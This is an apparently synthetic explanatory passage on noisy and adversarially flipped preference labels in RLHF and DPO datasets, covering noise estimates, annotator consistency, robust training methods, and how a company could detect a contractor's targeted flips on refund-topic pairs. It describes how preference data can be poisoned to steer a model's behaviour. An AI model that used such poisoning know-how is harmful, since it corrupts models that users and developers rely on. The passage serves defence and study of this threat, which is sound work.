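| Wang, adversarial case | Malicious flips | Flips of the winner at a rate of 5%, 10% or 20% |
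| Zhou and colleagues | An adversary who changes labels | Corruption of a random 10% of labels |
| *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* | Preferences that shift between training and use | New mixtures of the training rewards, and rewards absent from training |
| Yang and colleagues | An adversary who flips labels | Random, top-impact and targeted flips |

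These six are too few to estimate how common the mismatch is, and it matters more for some of the first four than for others. Wu and colleagues set out to resist label noise, so random flips are a suitable test. Wang calls the flips malicious, but the attacker in the experiment doesn't choose which labels to reverse.

The mismatch matters more for *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, which describes its main aim as testing how methods handle a change in preferences between training and evaluation. A uniform reversal changes the favourite in either every comparison or none. But the company's new customers would reverse the annotators' choices between warm and blunt replies while still preferring a correct refund policy to a wrong one.

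Random flips are popular because they require only a clean file and one line of code. A shift test needs preferences from a second population, and a targeted attack needs a target and a way to calculate the effect of each flip. For policies on frozen features, though, these tests take little compute. Yang and colleagues ran all four scenarios in their main comparison in about two hours on a single Apple computer.

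## How can one tell which threat a dataset faces?

Yang and colleagues knew what was wrong with each version of their dataset because they had introduced the faults themselves. A company has only one version of its dataset, and some of the labels will look wrong even if nobody made a mistake. Most published figures for "noise" in preference data count surprising labels, only some of which are errors.

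### What the noise estimates measure

A figure of about 25% recurs for Anthropic's dialogue data. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the human labels contradicted 25% of them, and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. DPO did better overall when trained on data with these labels reversed, and the paper concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

Annotators who labeled honestly could produce the same figure. Under Bradley-Terry, the worse response wins 25% of comparisons when the reward gap is 1.1, so even a reward model that had learned the true rewards would contradict a quarter of the labels. Reversing those labels would make the ranking clearer, which could improve the policy even though no annotator had made a mistake.

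For ranking alone, it may not matter much whether labels are flipped at random or uncertain because the rewards are close. Im and Li analyse both cases, and their error bounds are almost the same once they convert the uncertainty into a flip rate. But the cause matters for rDPO, because if labels are uncertain only because the rewards are close, it would enlarge every reward gap to correct for labelling errors that did not occur.

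Fujisawa and colleagues also arrived at about 25%, using Hölder-DPO, their redescending loss. They trained Phi-2 on the raw dialogue data and looked at the probability s that the trained model gives each recorded label. Their estimate of the mislabelled share simplifies to

1 − mean(s) · mean(s^γ) / mean(s^(1+γ)).

If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, all three means equal the share of correct labels, and the formula returns the exact flip rate. Real preferences are less clear-cut. Suppose the better response wins 80% of the time in every comparison and nobody has flipped any labels. A model with the right win rates then gives 80% of the labels a probability of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, and the formula returns 14% at the default γ = 2. Training with γ = 2 also pushes the model towards certainty, and a fully certain model would raise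 the estimate to 20%.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the estimate on film reviews, where they had flipped the labels themselves and removed close pairs. It was accurate for flip rates up to 20% and then levelled off. With 40% flipped, the answer depended heavily on γ:

| γ | Estimated flip rate | Flagged labels that were really flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% |
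| 6 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% |

Choosing the γ that recovers the flip rate requires already knowing that rate. The 25% estimate for Anthropic's data could therefore be too low, because the estimate levels off, or too high, because it counts close calls as errors. The estimate is more useful for comparing datasets, and Anthropic's had the highest of the three that Fujisawa and colleagues examined.

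The two flagged pairs that Fujisawa and colleagues print also show that a flagged label may not be a mistake. In one, a user asks how to snort cocaine, and in the other, where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. Both replies in each pair help the user to some extent, and the annotator rejected the one that the paper considers slightly more informative. Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels flipped because the more helpful reply lost, but an annotator trying to avoid harm would have made the same choices. Even so, removing the flagged pairs improved every method they tried, and DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the raw data, so discarding such pairs can be worthwhile whether or not the labels were mistakes.

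How noisy a dataset appears can depend heavily on the criterion used to check it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response was safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two responses and often both were harmful. In a sample of 49,388 Anthropic pairs, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. Keeping only pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser left 16% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 8% of the Anthropic sample. Yet Cleanlab flagged a smaller share of PKU-SafeRLHF than of any other dataset that Pan and colleagues tested.

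Some labels are wrong by any reasonable standard. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a dataset built on UltraFeedback, in which the prompt asks for a single number between 1 and 14 and nothing else. The preferred response starts with the right number but then adds a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, several of them wrong. The method estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct. A reader can confirm this error from the prompt alone, which is rarely possible in open-ended conversation.

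### Asking the same person again

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one annotator had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated from 0 to 100, 136 of 683 such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. Of these, 44 concerned exactly the same prompt and response. One annotator rated the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

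They read and sorted the 44 cases. In 25, they thought the content gave no basis for a stable preference. In 14, the annotator could reasonably have judged the response in more than one way, as with a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person rated 87 and later 54. Four looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled. These counts cover only the inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common each problem is in the dataset.

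In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts are. On prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of repeated judgements differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ordinary noise models are badly suited to this systematic difference. Part of the difference may come from the scale, though, since someone who rates nearly everything 100 will automatically be consistent. The researchers also leave open whether removing the highly inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

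Repeating questions does not reveal labels that are consistently wrong, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developers meant something else. So will a paid voter who always follows the same instructions.

### Checks that separate the causes

No single check distinguishes all the causes, but they leave different patterns:

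| Check | Random flips | Errors on hard pairs | Different tastes | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again | Answers vary on all kinds of pairs | Answers vary mostly on hard pairs | People repeat their own answers | Attackers may be perfectly consistent |
| Include pairs with an obvious answer | Misses at the flip rate | Few misses | Few misses | Few misses unless these pairs are the target |
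| Relabel pairs and compare by topic | Every lead had shrunk by the same proportion | Leads had shrunk most on hard topics | Little change if the same mix of people relabels | A few leads reverse |
| Compare annotators and sources | Similar error rates | Similar error rates on equally hard pairs | Clusters of people who agree | One source or period may stand out |

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of a dataset to estimate its noise rate. For the company's 100,000 pairs, that means 5,000 new labels. If the better reply typically wins 73% of the time, the old and new labels will differ on about 1,970 of those pairs by chance, even if every labeler is honest. The contractor's 500 reversals would add only about 12 differences, well within the random variation.

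The company would also catch the contractor if it broke down the same 5,000 labels by topic. About 50 of them would be for refund pairs, where the better reply won only 23% of the labels in the altered file but should win about 73% of the new ones. Rarer topics need extra sampling, and this check may still miss an attacker whose target spans many topics.

Trusted sets are often much smaller. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes sets of 256 and 512 pairs for one of its comparisons, in which the researchers reversed a label only when three language models all judged it wrong. With 256 pairs, one can estimate a 20% error rate to within about five percentage points, but only two or three of them would concern refunds. Models that share a bias towards long answers could also agree on a wrong label.

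Records of where the labels came from can settle some cases without anyone judging the preferences themselves. If the company stored a checksum (a short code that changes whenever the file does) when the vendor delivered the data, it would notice the contractor's edits at once, and a backup would show which labels he changed. A checksum can't detect false votes that were in the file from the start. To find those, the company needs to know which account cast each vote and when.

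Knowing when each label was made also helps in checking the labels of honest annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether an annotator's condition while working shifts the labels systematically, and whether that shift carries over into the trained model. Comparing labels from early and late in a session would test for such a shift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter slower drift, and evaluation that controls for length to counter judges' preference for long answers.

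Disagreement between annotators needs more care than drift does. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logically contradictory labels as errors, but not cases where two annotators agree on the ranking and one grades the losing response "normal" while the other grades it "bad". *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, so cleaning a dataset by majority vote may remove labels from people a company will later want to serve.

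The company can detect shift by training without data from one country or from the most recent months, then testing on the data it left out. If the policy does worse on that data, asking people from the held-out group to judge the training pairs helps explain why. If their answers differ from the original annotators', preferences have changed; otherwise, the likelier cause is a change in the prompts or responses.

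### When the validation set has the same fault

Developers usually choose a method's settings by holding back part of the file, but the held-back part contains whatever is wrong with the rest. The examples used so far show how this can favour the wrong choice:

| Setting | Options | Result on data held back from the file | Result on the data that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate ε, true value 0.2 | 0 or 0.2 | Loss of 0.63 or 0.67 | Loss of 0.54 or 0.50 |
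| Attack budget K, refund pairs | Attack succeeds or fails | Accuracy of 77% or 23% | Accuracy of 27% or 73% |
| Radius ρ, new market | 0 or a wide ball | Loss of 0.63 or 0.69 | Loss of 0.90 or 0.69 |

In the first row, plain DPO fits the noisy win rate of 68%, so it scores well on held-out labels that are also noisy. In the second, most held-out refund labels are also reversed, so a policy that resisted the attack looks worse. In the third, the file is accurate but contains no customers from abroad, so any protection against shift looks unnecessary.

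### The cost of a wrong setting

rDPO needs a flip rate ε, Trim-K a number of flips K, and distributionally robust training a radius ρ. If the value is too low, part of the problem remains. If it is too high, rDPO exaggerates preferences, Trim-K discards useful pairs and robust training flattens preferences.

Yang and colleagues measured the harm from a false alarm by running their defences on a clean dataset while assuming that an attacker had flipped 30% of it. Trim-K ended at a divergence of 0.018 from the clean policy and Soft Trim-K at 0.007. If the clean policy split two replies 50–50, these divergences would mean splits of about 59–41 and 56–44, compared with roughly 70–30 for WDPO and KLDPO. Unnecessary trimming therefore did fairly little harm in this test, even at an extreme setting.

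They also fixed a targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varied the share that the defender assumed. For Stanford Human Preferences, the divergences were:

| Assumed share | Trim-K | Trim-K with a penalty on distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| 4% | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| 16% | 0.088 | 0.038 |
| 32% | 0.089 | 0.036 |

Setting K to the correct share did not give the best result in either column. In the held-out test, K = 0 was nearly always best for Trim-K alone, but with the penalty added, K = 32% was best in eight of nine runs. A value of K that works well therefore can't be used to estimate how many labels someone has flipped. A real defender would also lack the clean policy for comparison.

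### Three projects

Suppose a company has 30,000 crowd-labeled pairs with three votes each, and showed 1,000 of them to the same people again a week later. Different annotators agree on 70% of pairs, and the same annotator agrees with their earlier answer on 71%, so differences in taste explain very little of the disagreement. On 500 pairs with an obvious answer, annotators choose wrongly 6% of the time. rDPO suits this dataset, with ε at about 0.05, slightly below the measured error rate. Before using it, the company should have experts relabel some difficult pairs. If errors are far more common there, a single flip rate would overcorrect the easy pairs, and a method that limits each label's influence, such as R³M, would be a better choice. If annotators had agreed with their earlier answers 85% of the time, the company would instead need to decide whose taste to serve.

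When a dataset consists of scraped public votes, anyone can vote, nobody votes twice on the same pair, and some people may want to promote a particular kind of answer. The developers should limit how many votes each account contributes, look for bursts of votes from new accounts, and have their own staff relabel a sample, broken down by topic. If the staff labels reverse a topic's majority, the developers should replace its votes with staff labels. They should also use staff labels to choose the settings. If an attacker could plausibly control 20% of the votes, a penalty on distance from a reference trained on trusted labels is worthwhile. If they think an attacker could control at most 5%, plain DPO is reasonable, since in Yang and colleagues' tests the penalty did more harm than an attack of that size. rDPO and Dr. DPO are poor choices here because both can amplify a targeted attack.

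If the company is entering a new market, it should spend its money on surveying customers there. Suppose 200 of them each compare a warm reply with a blunt one, and the warm reply wins 32% of the time. If these customers have the same two tastes as the annotators, about 20% of them prefer warm replies, give or take 11 percentage points. The company can then centre its ball on this mix with a radius of 0.11, instead of on the old mix with a radius of 0.6. Robust training then fits a win rate of 39% for the warm reply instead of 50%, so the assistant favours the blunt one. If the company can't survey anyone before launch but already operates in several countries, it can train with each country left out in turn and choose the radius that works best on the left-out countries.
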